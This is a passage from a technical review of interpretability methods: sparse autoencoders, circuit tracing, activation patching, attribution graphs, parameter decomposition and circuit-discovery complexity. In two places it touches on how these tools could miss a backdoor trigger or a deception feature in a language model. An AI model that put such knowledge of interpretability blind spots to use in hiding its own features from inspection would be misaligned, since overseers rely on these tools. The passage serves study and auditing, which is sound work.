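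Finding the true feature directions requires that few features are active at once compared with the number of dimensions they share. If two of the three features in the plane are usually active, a dictionary rotated by 10° from the true directions can also rebuild every state exactly from two directions. Only inputs with a single active feature give a reason to prefer the true dictionary, because it can rebuild them from one direction while the rotated dictionary needs two.

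Finally, training may fail to find the right dictionary even if the data determine it. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations made from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Features were active independently of each other, with an average of 20 active at a time. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 latents and the right sparsity target, settings that nobody can be sure of with a language model.

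When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so the data contained enough information to recover them. Three other types of SAE (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which learns a dictionary with several nested sizes) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

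In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered 7% to 9%. The features they found were almost all among the most common, which contribute most to the reconstruction error. A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right directions.

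Shi and colleagues review theorems that guarantee recovery, but each depends on its own assumptions about how the activations arise or what the researcher can observe. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes an SAE that learns from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. The SAE provably recovers those concepts, up to order and scale. But it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the pairs. A latent for sentiment would require pairs that differ in sentiment alone.

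### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with a dictionary, but researchers can check whether repeated training produces the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Each had 32,768 latents and received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random seed for the initial weights differed.

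Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other, making the average similarity as high as possible. They counted a latent as shared if pairing by encoder weights and pairing by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% of latents met this standard. In a larger test on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, 30% did.

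They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these had clear descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The latent paired with it in another SAE responded to fragments of longer words, and the similarity between the two was 0.10. A single training run therefore misses some features that people would find easy to interpret.

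*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 96 seeds on the residual stream of GPT-2. On average, about 75% of the other 95 SAEs contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to a given latent. This is higher than the 42% for Pythia, but the model and layer were different, the dictionary was half the size, and the test compared only decoder directions.

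Most latents reappeared in either nearly all of the other SAEs or almost none of them. The table shows the share of latents that reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs (stable) and in at most 5% (unstable), for SAE types with similar sparsity.

| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
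| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The older ReLU type is the most stable but reconstructs activations less well. Longer training makes TopK SAEs more stable, but about 8% of their latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Even a stable latent may not match a feature, because all the SAEs could have the same error.

#### Do the unstable latents matter?

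Unstable latents are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one when they compared the effects of removing each kind. Removing the stable latents still harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions much more. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

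Most of what an SAE captures about GPT-2's ordinary behaviour is therefore reproducible. This is less reassuring for someone looking for a rare feature, such as a backdoor trigger, which might barely affect average loss.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable latents are different ways to divide the same space, just as a rotated dictionary can span the same plane. They tested this on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time across seeds, while the other 80 reappeared with almost every seed.

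In GPT-2, the directions of unstable latents from one seed also lay largely in the space occupied by those from another seed. But this space was broad. Its effective dimension, a measure of how many dimensions the directions spread across, was about 60% of the stream's 768 dimensions, compared with 80% for stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this mechanism explains every unstable latent.

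One attempt to fix this instability pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the result. The new dictionary was much more stable and explained almost as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE. However, the method requires several training runs instead of one, and the final training made some of the latents less reproducible again.

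### Larger dictionaries and curved features

The choice of dictionary size also affects the result. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs of different sizes with a method they call stitching, which sorts the latents of a larger SAE into those that resemble latents in a smaller one and those that are new. New latents mean that the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

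Larger SAEs add missing features, but they also replace general latents with several specific ones, so researchers cannot simply keep enlarging the dictionary until nothing new appears. Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on an SAE's decoder directions and found that even the specific latents could be broken down into interpretable parts. They conclude that larger SAEs are unlikely to lead to one set of units that suits every purpose, and that the choice of size is subjective.

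The sparsity penalty helps explain why latents combine several properties. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Suppose the network represents these two properties by perpendicular directions of length 1. With a separate latent for each, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 whenever "lion" occurs. A single latent that points along their sum reconstructs the same state with a penalty of about 1.41. The SAE can therefore lower the penalty by using this combined latent for "lion" and leaving the general one inactive. Someone who relied on the general latent's label would then wrongly conclude that "lion" does not start with L.

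Some representations may not consist of single directions. Shi and colleagues cite studies of language models in which some quantities vary along curves and some concepts take up several dimensions. For example, a network might store the time of day as a point on a circle. An SAE could cover the circle with three latents 120° apart, labelled "around midnight", "around 8 a.m." and "around 4 p.m.". An SAE trained with another seed could have latents for 2 a.m., 10 a.m. and 6 p.m. Both sets of labels would predict activations well, but neither would describe the circle. Bhalla and colleagues (2026), cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, argue that dictionaries should be expected to vary with the seed for concepts like this.

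### Random networks and random dictionaries

Tests against random baselines check whether good scores require anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared trained models with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, and with the models before training. As a further control, they replaced each token's usual embedding in a trained model with a new random vector every time the token occurred.

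For each SAE, a language model wrote and tested descriptions of 100 latents. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the control were close to chance. In the smallest model, the scores for the trained and random networks differed more clearly.

A random network can do well on this test because it still responds similarly to the same word each time. In one untrained model, a latent responded to the word "trainers" wherever it occurred, a pattern that is easy to describe. The control failed because it removed this consistency.

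Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each latent, and here the trained and random models differed. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as we would expect of abstract features, while those in random models still responded to only one or a few. They conclude that the average score doesn't capture this difference, but they don't conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

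Comparing SAEs trained with different seeds shows the difference more clearly. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although the descriptions of some latents still scored well.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. In one baseline, they froze the decoder directions at their random initial values and trained only the rest of the SAE. In a "soft-frozen" baseline, each direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its initial value.

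The soft-frozen SAEs came close to fully trained ones. They explained 79% of the variance instead of 85%, and descriptions of their latents scored 0.88 instead of 0.90. SAEs with completely frozen directions explained only 58% of the variance. But a classifier that detected a concept such as sentiment from one latent was right 70% of the time with either frozen or trained directions. In a dictionary of this size, some latents will match almost any concept by chance.

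The soft-frozen baseline is only partly random. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's stream, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, but moving it as far as the rule allows can raise its cosine similarity with the feature from about 0 to 0.6. That is too low to count as a match in the seed comparisons, but high enough to carry a lot of information about the feature. The completely frozen baseline is a stricter test, and trained SAEs clearly beat it on reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a judgment of the method.

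### Useful without being unique

Given their results, Paulo and Belrose treat a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not a complete list of the features a model uses. This is reasonable in principle. In the plane, the true dictionary and the turned one can produce exactly the same states, so they allow the same edits to the network's state.

The most direct evidence comes from an editing test that Korznikov and colleagues ran on their SAEs. They replaced some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". After a successful edit, Gemma outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. Fully trained BatchTopK SAEs typically scored 0.72 to 0.74, and soft-frozen ones reached up to 0.78. Completely frozen ones still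 scored 0.57 to 0.62.

Very different dictionaries can therefore support similar edits, as the pragmatic view predicts. This makes a successful edit weak evidence that a dictionary contains the network's own features. Some of the success also comes from a mask, separate from the SAE, that the test trains to choose which latents to replace.

It is less clear whether SAEs are more useful than simpler methods. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies in which SAEs did poorly on practical tasks or generalised badly, while Shi and colleagues find that recovered features help with detection and intervention in particular settings. Someone who knows which property to look for and has labelled examples can train a probe. The advantage of an SAE is that it can suggest properties nobody thought to label, which researchers can then test by intervention.

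Joshi and colleagues add that success on one set of prompts may not carry over to another. They cite cases where a probe predicted a property accurately, but adding the probe's direction to the activations didn't reliably change the model's behaviour. Anyone who claims that a latent is useful should therefore specify what it is useful for and on which inputs.

Some uses require a complete dictionary. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and use the list to verify, for example, that the model will never lie. But if training with each new seed can produce interpretable latents that earlier runs missed, failing to find a latent for deception is weak evidence that the model has no such feature.

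## Tracing and decomposing the computation in the weights

A dictionary of features lists properties that a state may contain. It doesn't show how the network computed those properties or what later layers do with them. That information is in the weights and wiring, but we can't interpret a single weight until we know what the values at both of its ends represent. The easiest networks to interpret are therefore those where we can multiply weights together until the product connects words to words.

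### Multiplying weights until both ends are tokens

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues studied small transformers with attention layers but no MLP layers, and left normalisation out of the equations. With only one attention layer, a token can affect the prediction in two ways. Its embedding can pass straight through the residual stream to the readout, or an attention head can copy information about the token to a later position.

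The direct path is the product W_E W_U, where W_E holds one embedding per row and W_U turns the final stream into a score for every possible next token. This product can only represent how likely one token is to follow another immediately, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Each head adds two more products:

QK circuit: W_E W_Q W_Kᵀ W_Eᵀ

OV circuit: W_E W_V W_O W_U

The QK circuit is a table of how strongly each token attends to each possible earlier token. The OV circuit is a table of how much attending to a token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. Rotating the residual stream or changing the coordinates inside a head leaves both tables the same. An interpreter therefore needs to know the layout, how the parts connect and the vocabulary, but not what any coordinate means.

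Together, the tables describe three-token patterns that Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. For example, a head may attend from "in" back to "keep" and raise the score of "mind", which helps the model complete "keep it in mind". It may also attend from "at" back to "keep" and raise the score of "bay". But the OV circuit depends only on the token the head attends to, so attending to "keep" raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay", whether the current token is "in" or "at". The head therefore also makes "keep it in bay" and "keep it at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors by reading the weights.

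They also found that 10 of the 12 heads in one model mostly copied tokens. Some copying was less obvious. The name "Ralph" is a single token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier "Ralph" and predict "alph".

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of these models to knowing how to query a large database. A person can look up what any given entry does but can't keep the whole table in mind.

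#### The induction circuit

Heads in a second attention layer can use the first layer's output. Suppose the text so far is "blue seven door blue". If the sequence is repeating, the next token should be "seven". A first-layer head can find the earlier "blue", but copying from that position would only give "blue" again, and the model needs the token that came after it.

A previous-token head in the first layer makes this possible. At each position, it copies information about the token one place back.

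| Position | Token | Information from the first-layer head | Matches a search for "blue"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | No earlier token | No |
| 2 | seven | Previous token was "blue" | Yes |
| 3 | door | Previous token was "seven" | No |
| 4 | blue | Previous token was "door" | No |

At position 4, a second-layer head computes its query from the current token, "blue". It computes its keys from the information in the third column, so position 2 matches best. The head attends there, and its OV circuit raises the score of that position's token, "seven". Elhage and colleagues call this second head an induction head.

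The weights allow a direct check. The path from a token, through the first head, to the second head's keys gives another table of tokens:

W_E W_Q2 W_K2ᵀ W_O1ᵀ W_V1ᵀ W_Eᵀ,

where 1 and 2 mark the two heads. If the explanation is right, tokens should generally score highly with themselves in this table. The second head's OV circuit should also raise the score of the token it attends to. Elhage and colleagues summarised each table by its eigenvalues, which tend to be positive when a matrix maps tokens to themselves, and both tables had strongly positive eigenvalues for every induction head. They don't consider this conclusive, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own scores.

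A behavioural test supports the same explanation. The researchers gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so ordinary statistics about which words go together couldn't have helped. The induction heads still attended to the right places. They also found induction heads in larger models.

This method can't analyze most of a standard transformer, because about two thirds of the parameters are in MLP layers. Leaving those layers out can hide a real effect, as it does in the toy transformer. The product of the weights from "not" through the head to the score is 0, because the readout doesn't use the coordinate that the head writes to. But the head still changes the score from +4 to −2 through the MLP layer.

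### Swapping one value at a time

Activation patching works on any architecture, because it runs the network as it is and changes one value. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on a "clean" input and save its activations.
2. Run it on a changed input of the same length that leads to a different output.
3. Run the changed input again, but replace one activation with the saved value from the clean run, and let the network compute everything after it as usual.
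4. Measure how far the output has moved towards the clean result, then repeat the test with another activation.

For the toy transformer, the clean input is "not good", which scores −2, and the changed input is "good good", which scores +4. The next table shows what happens when we copy single values from the clean run into the changed run.

| Value copied from the clean run | New score | Share of the difference restored |
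|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the first token | −2 | 100% |
| Embedding of the second token | +4 | 0% |
| Attention output at the second token | −2 | 100% |
| First MLP unit at the second token | 0 | 67% |
| Second MLP unit at the second token | +2 | 33% |

The difference between the inputs starts at the first token, reaches the second through the attention head and affects the score through both MLP units. We could have found this route without knowing what any of the values mean. But the test doesn't show what the MLP units compute, and it only detects the effects of values that differ between the two inputs. Both inputs end in "good", so copying that word's embedding from one input to the other doesn't change the score, even though the score depends on it.

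Patching can also miss a component if another one can compensate for it. Suppose n is 1 if "not" is present and 0 otherwise. Component A writes n, component B writes ReLU(n − A), and the output is A + B. In the clean run A is 1 and B is 0, while in the changed run both are 0. If we copy A's value from the changed run into the clean run, B rises to 1 and the output stays the same. Copying B's value has no effect either, because it is 0 in both runs. Someone who tested the components one at a time would conclude that neither matters, but replacing both reduces the output to 0.

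Copying in the opposite direction does detect A, because putting its value of 1 into the changed run raises the output from 0 to 1. This tests whether A is enough to produce the effect. We can also detect A by changing it while holding B at its original value, which tests how much A contributes directly.

Real networks also have backup components. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang and colleagues removed attention heads in GPT-2 that copy a person's name to the output, and other heads partly took over. Testing every pair of components would catch two-part backups, but 1,000 components form 499,500 pairs, and catching three-part backups would require testing about 166 million groups of three.

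### Attribution graphs

Patching shows that a value matters, but the researcher must still choose which values to test. Single MLP units are often hard to label, and features from a sparse autoencoder are usually combinations of many units, each with its own non-linear step. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* explains that this makes it hard to trace one feature's effect on another through an MLP layer.

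A transcoder avoids the problem by replacing the MLP layer with one that has more units, only a few of which are active at a time. It predicts the original layer's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activation it receives. Each transcoder feature therefore represents a step of the computation as well as a property of a state.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. They trained these transcoders for an 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then built a separate graph for each prompt, with nodes for the active features, the input tokens and the likely outputs.

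For each prompt, they hold the attention proportions and the normalisation factors at the values from the original run. With these fixed, one feature's direct effect on the input of another is linear:

effect of s on t = a_s × w_st,

where a_s is the activation of feature s and w_st adds up all the direct routes from s to t through the stream and the attention heads. If a_s is 2 and w_st is 0.5, feature s adds 1 to the input of feature t. Adding up all the incoming edges gives feature t's total input. A program removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes to about a tenth while losing around 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

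#### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph shows two main routes, one for the last digit and one for approximate size. In the first, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which promotes sums ending in 5. In the second, features for a number near 30 and a number near 59, among others, lead to a feature for sums near 92. Together, the two routes single out 95.

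Ameisen and colleagues tested this in Haiku itself by setting groups of features to the negative of their original values. When they did this to the features for a number ending in 6, the features along the last-digit route weakened and the size route stayed mostly intact. Haiku's answer changed to 98. The tens digit was still correct, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

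The graph explains more than a probe that detects the sum, because it shows how intermediate results combine and predicts which ones will change after an intervention. The computation it shows also differs from the method taught in school, which carries from the ones column to get the tens digit.

#### What the graphs leave out

The transcoders copy the MLP layers imperfectly. When the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model replaced all of the model's MLP layers, the most likely next token stayed the same for 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts that the original model got wrong or that were very easy for it. To make a graph match the original run exactly, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part of each MLP output as an error node. These nodes have no incoming edges, so when one has a large effect, the graph can't trace that effect back any further.

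Two scores measure this gap. The completeness score is the share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from nodes other than error nodes. The replacement score is stricter and covers whole paths from the input tokens to the output. In one representative graph, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, they were 0.78 and 0.37.

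A graph with no errors could still show the wrong mechanism, since different computations can produce the same result. Ameisen and colleagues therefore compared the graph's predicted effect of one feature on another with the actual effect of removing the first. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph put the effects in exactly the right order. They also made the same change in the original network and its replacement. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew in later layers.

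Cross-layer features can also hide steps. On one prompt, a graph from single-layer transcoders contained a chain of seven features for Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer graph replaced the chain with features from the first layer. That makes the graph easier to read, but it misrepresents the computation if the original network uses the intermediate steps.

The largest gap is that a graph shows what information an attention head moves, but not why the head attended to that position, because the attention proportions are fixed. Ameisen and colleagues also kept them fixed in most of their interventions, so those experiments couldn't reveal effects on attention that were missing from the graph.

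The researchers reported getting satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are successes. Even a good graph covers only one prompt. They tried to find connections that hold for every prompt by calculating the direct weights between features, but many of the largest weights joined features that are never active together. Weighting the connections by how often the features occur together removed many of these, but also strongly changed which of the remaining connections looked important.

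Other groups can now use the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that produces graphs for several open models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, describes replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) mentions building attribution graphs from sparse autoencoder features as well.

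### Splitting the weights themselves

A transcoder is a new set of weights that imitates the original weights. Parameter decomposition instead splits the original weights into pieces that add up to them, aiming to need only a few pieces for each input.

The toy network's MLP output matrix can be split into two pieces, one containing the first unit's outgoing weights, (0, −4), and the other containing the second unit's, (0, 1). For "not good", only the first unit is active, so we can remove the second piece without changing the score. For "good" alone, we can remove the first piece. In a larger network, the useful pieces may not correspond to single units or attention heads.

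Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide each weight matrix W into

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each piece reads how far the incoming activation points along v and writes that amount along u. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Δ is whatever the pieces leave out, so the pieces and Δ always add up to the matrix exactly. A second network estimates the importance g of each piece at each token, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (fully needed).

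#### Removing pieces in any combination

Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to stay about the same whichever supposedly unneeded pieces they remove, in whole or in part. Only testing the removal of all those pieces together could miss some that the network uses, because their effects can cancel. If one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it, so the network was using both.

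To test this, the method multiplies each piece by a number between its importance and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 has to stay unchanged, while a piece with an importance of 0 can be multiplied by anything from 0 to 1. The method can't try every combination of these numbers, so it tries random ones and also searches for those that do the most damage. This search is the adversarial part of adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

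Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output after randomly weakening unneeded pieces |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output after the most damaging weakening that the search finds |
| Importance minimality | Using many pieces for one token |
| Frequency minimality | Using the same piece for many tokens |
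| Difference penalty | A large Δ |

The frequency loss is meant to stop unrelated computations from sharing a piece. For each token, it multiplies a piece's importance by log₂(1 + n), where n is the piece's total importance over a batch of text. (The full formula first raises each importance to a power.) If one piece performs two computations and has an importance of 1 on 14 tokens, its frequency loss is 14 × log₂15, or about 55. If two pieces each perform one of the computations and have an importance of 1 on seven tokens each, their combined frequency loss is 2 × 7 × log₂8 = 42. The importance loss alone would be the same in both cases.

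#### Results on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 pieces for its 24 attention and MLP matrices, and the decomposition used about 10,000. On average, the model needed 205 of them to process a token.

The method used about the same number of pieces regardless of how many were available. In a test with half to four times the original number available, each run used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces by a somewhat stricter count. Transcoders of the same model used more features when given larger dictionaries, often by splitting features found with smaller ones. The method's stable count is an important advantage if we want the number of parts to depend on the network and not on the interpreter's settings.

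The decomposition did not fully preserve the model's performance. The original model had a prediction loss of 2.71 (lower is better). When the unneeded pieces were randomly weakened, the loss was 2.84, which the original had reached after 27% of its training. With only the pieces of non-zero importance, the loss was 2.94, which the original had reached after 12%. The decomposed model performed reasonably well when the search for damaging combinations took 20 steps, but its predictions collapsed at 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches isn't necessarily desirable, but they don't have a clear standard for how much is enough.

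#### Computations shared among attention heads

Because each piece of an attention matrix can span all the heads in its layer, the method can find computations that no single head performs alone. Bushnaq and colleagues looked most closely at the model's second attention layer. One head in that layer gave about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and several others also favoured recent tokens. One query piece, paired with one key piece, accounted for this behaviour in all these heads. Removing that query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference.

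The same query piece also works with a key piece for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, which leads several heads to attend to the last boundary in the text. Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It works with two other key pieces that respond to "it", "there" and similar words, and usually matters only if one of these words came earlier. This detector sometimes mistakenly attends to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence. Unlike attribution graphs with fixed attention, this kind of account explains why the model attends to a particular token.

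#### Six pieces or 150?

Bushnaq and colleagues also drew graphs of how pieces affect each other on single prompts. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of pieces that still predicted "her" and found a set of six. Four carried information about femaleness from "princess" to "lost", and two responded to the verb and promoted a pronoun. With only these six, the probability rose to 0.895.

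This six-piece explanation fails the adversarial test. When the researchers searched for a damaging way to restore some of the other pieces, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six pieces were enough to promote the right word, but they left out whatever keeps other parts of the network from promoting different ones. A set that also had to resist adversarial restoration contained 150 pieces, and the test still reduced the probability of "her" to 0.443.

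A second example shows how the simpler test, which switches off everything outside the graph, can mislead. The model predicts a closing angle bracket after "< u , v" with a probability of 0.547. Removing certain attention pieces from the full model reduced this to 0.015, so they clearly matter. But when Bushnaq and colleagues ran only the pieces in their graph, removing the same attention pieces left the probability at almost 1. They think the problem affects much of the earlier research that identifies circuits with this kind of test.

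The criticism is persuasive, but the six-piece account is still useful. The account describes a route that can produce the answer, and the same six pieces also predicted "her" after "The lady lost". It is wrong only if taken as a full description of how the network makes the prediction. The 150-piece account is a better candidate for a full description, but the researchers didn't try to understand all of it.

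#### Editing a piece by hand

If we understand a piece of the weights, we should be able to change it and predict the result. Bushnaq and colleagues found several pieces that are active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but rarely on the same character elsewhere. They replaced the write direction u of one of these pieces with the direction that raises the score of the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o", and the edit had limited effects on other text.

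The researchers compared the hand edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small adjustment to a weight matrix. LoRAs trained on 10 examples caused less unwanted change near emoticons than the hand edit did, but more in the rest of the text. LoRAs trained on 947 examples caused less in both places. VPD isn't yet the best way to edit a model, but the hand edit needed no further training and had the effect the researchers expected. The LoRAs also benefited from the decomposition, because the researchers had used it to choose the training examples.

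### Training a network to have readable wiring

All of these methods try to simplify a network after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network simpler from the start. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing almost all of the weights to be zero. Each unit then has only a few connections, so it can't easily combine many unrelated signals, and there are fewer paths to trace.

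To find the circuit for a task, the researchers removed as many units as they could while maintaining the model's performance, fixing each removed unit at its average value. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar prediction loss.

One circuit selects the single or double quotation mark that closes a piece of text. An early MLP layer has one unit that is active for both kinds of mark and another that is positive for one kind and negative for the other. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. A programmer might write a similar algorithm. Each of the two variables is a single unit, so dictionary learning wasn't needed to extract them.

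The main drawback is that the sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. At a fixed size, a sparser model has simpler circuits but makes worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had not managed to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Bushnaq and colleagues' criticism may also apply, since holding the other units at their averages tests only one of the many ways to remove them.

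Sparse training can show what readable circuits look like, even if it continues to need too much compute for the largest models. But it can't explain an existing model directly, because the sparse model is a different network and may have learned a different algorithm.

### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which form about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets. Nobody could test them all to find the smallest one that preserves a behaviour. A good algorithm can sometimes solve a problem without checking most of the possibilities, but there are reasons to think that no algorithm can always do this for circuits.

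Imagine a network whose output is 1 only if it meets four conditions, and whose units A to E each meet some of them:

| Unit | Conditions it meets |
|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 |
| B | 3 and 4 |
| C | 1 and 3 |
| D | 2 |
| E | 4 |

The smallest sufficient circuit is A and B. Suppose we remove units one by one, starting with A and then B, and keep each removal that leaves the output unchanged. C, D and E remain, and each is now necessary, so the search stops with three units although two would be enough.

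We can try every subset of five units, but with thousands of units and conditions, finding the smallest circuit becomes the set cover problem. No known algorithm solves that problem both quickly and exactly in every case. ReLU units can implement any such table, so a method that quickly found the smallest circuit in every network would also solve set cover quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

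In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved that many versions of circuit discovery are intractable for networks made of ordinary layers, unless widely held assumptions about computation are false. Several remain hard even if we accept an approximate answer or limit certain properties of the network, such as its depth.

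These worst-case results show that any fast method fails on some networks, but not that trained language models are among them. Programs routinely solve large scheduling and hardware-checking problems that are also intractable in the worst case, because practical examples have structure that the hardest ones lack. Trained networks may have helpful structure too, and gradients often indicate which components to try first. Sparse training and parameter decomposition are both meant to provide more of this structure.

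Interpreters can also aim for a weaker goal, a sufficient circuit with at least one component it can't do without, which Adolfi and colleagues show is easy to find. A search puts the components in any order and removes the first half. If the behaviour survives, the search removes more, and if not, it puts some back. It halves the range of possible cutoffs each time until it finds a point where removing one more component breaks the behaviour. For 1,000 components, this takes about ten tests. The remaining circuit is sufficient on the inputs tested, but it may be far from the smallest.

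Checking a circuit can be as difficult as finding it. The six pieces for "her" were easy to find and passed the usual test, but only a search for damaging combinations showed how much they left out. Finding one such combination proves that an account is incomplete. If the search finds none, a longer search might still find one, as happened when Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of steps from 20 to 160.

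## Whether the recovered explanation is the only one

Even if a circuit passes every test, other circuits may pass them too. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. For example, x + y = 10 doesn't identify x, but adding x − y = 2 fixes it at 6. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call an explanation of a network identifiable if no other explanation meets the same criteria. Having several explanations for one fixed set of weights is a different problem from weight symmetries, where many sets of weights compute the same function.

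### One swap in a two-variable algorithm

Many of the relevant tests rely on causal abstraction. Researchers propose a simple algorithm, map the network's states to the algorithm's variables, and check whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses this idea to define what it takes for a system to carry out an algorithm.

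One of their examples is an algorithm that takes four bits, x1 to x4. It computes B1 (whether the first two bits are equal) and B2 (whether the last two are equal), and answers yes if B1 and B2 agree. A simplified version of their network does this with four hidden units, which hold ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x1), ReLU(x3 − x4) and ReLU(x4 − x3). Later units add the first two to get a, add the other two to get b, and output |a − b|, where 0 means yes. The proposed mapping assigns the first two hidden units to B1 and the other two to B2. Each variable is "yes" when its two units have equal values.

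An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on one input, the base, but sets one variable to the value it would have for a second input, the source. It then does the same to the matching units in the network.

| Run | Input | B1 | B2 | Algorithm's answer | Hidden units | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 0 | yes | yes | yes | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 (yes) |
| Source | 1, 0, 1, 0 | no | no | yes | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 (yes) |
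| Base with B1 from source | 1, 1, 0, 0 | no | yes | no | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 (no) |

Each input produces a yes on its own, but the algorithm predicts that the swap will produce a no, and the network does output no. The swap in the network is activation patching, with the algorithm used to predict the result.

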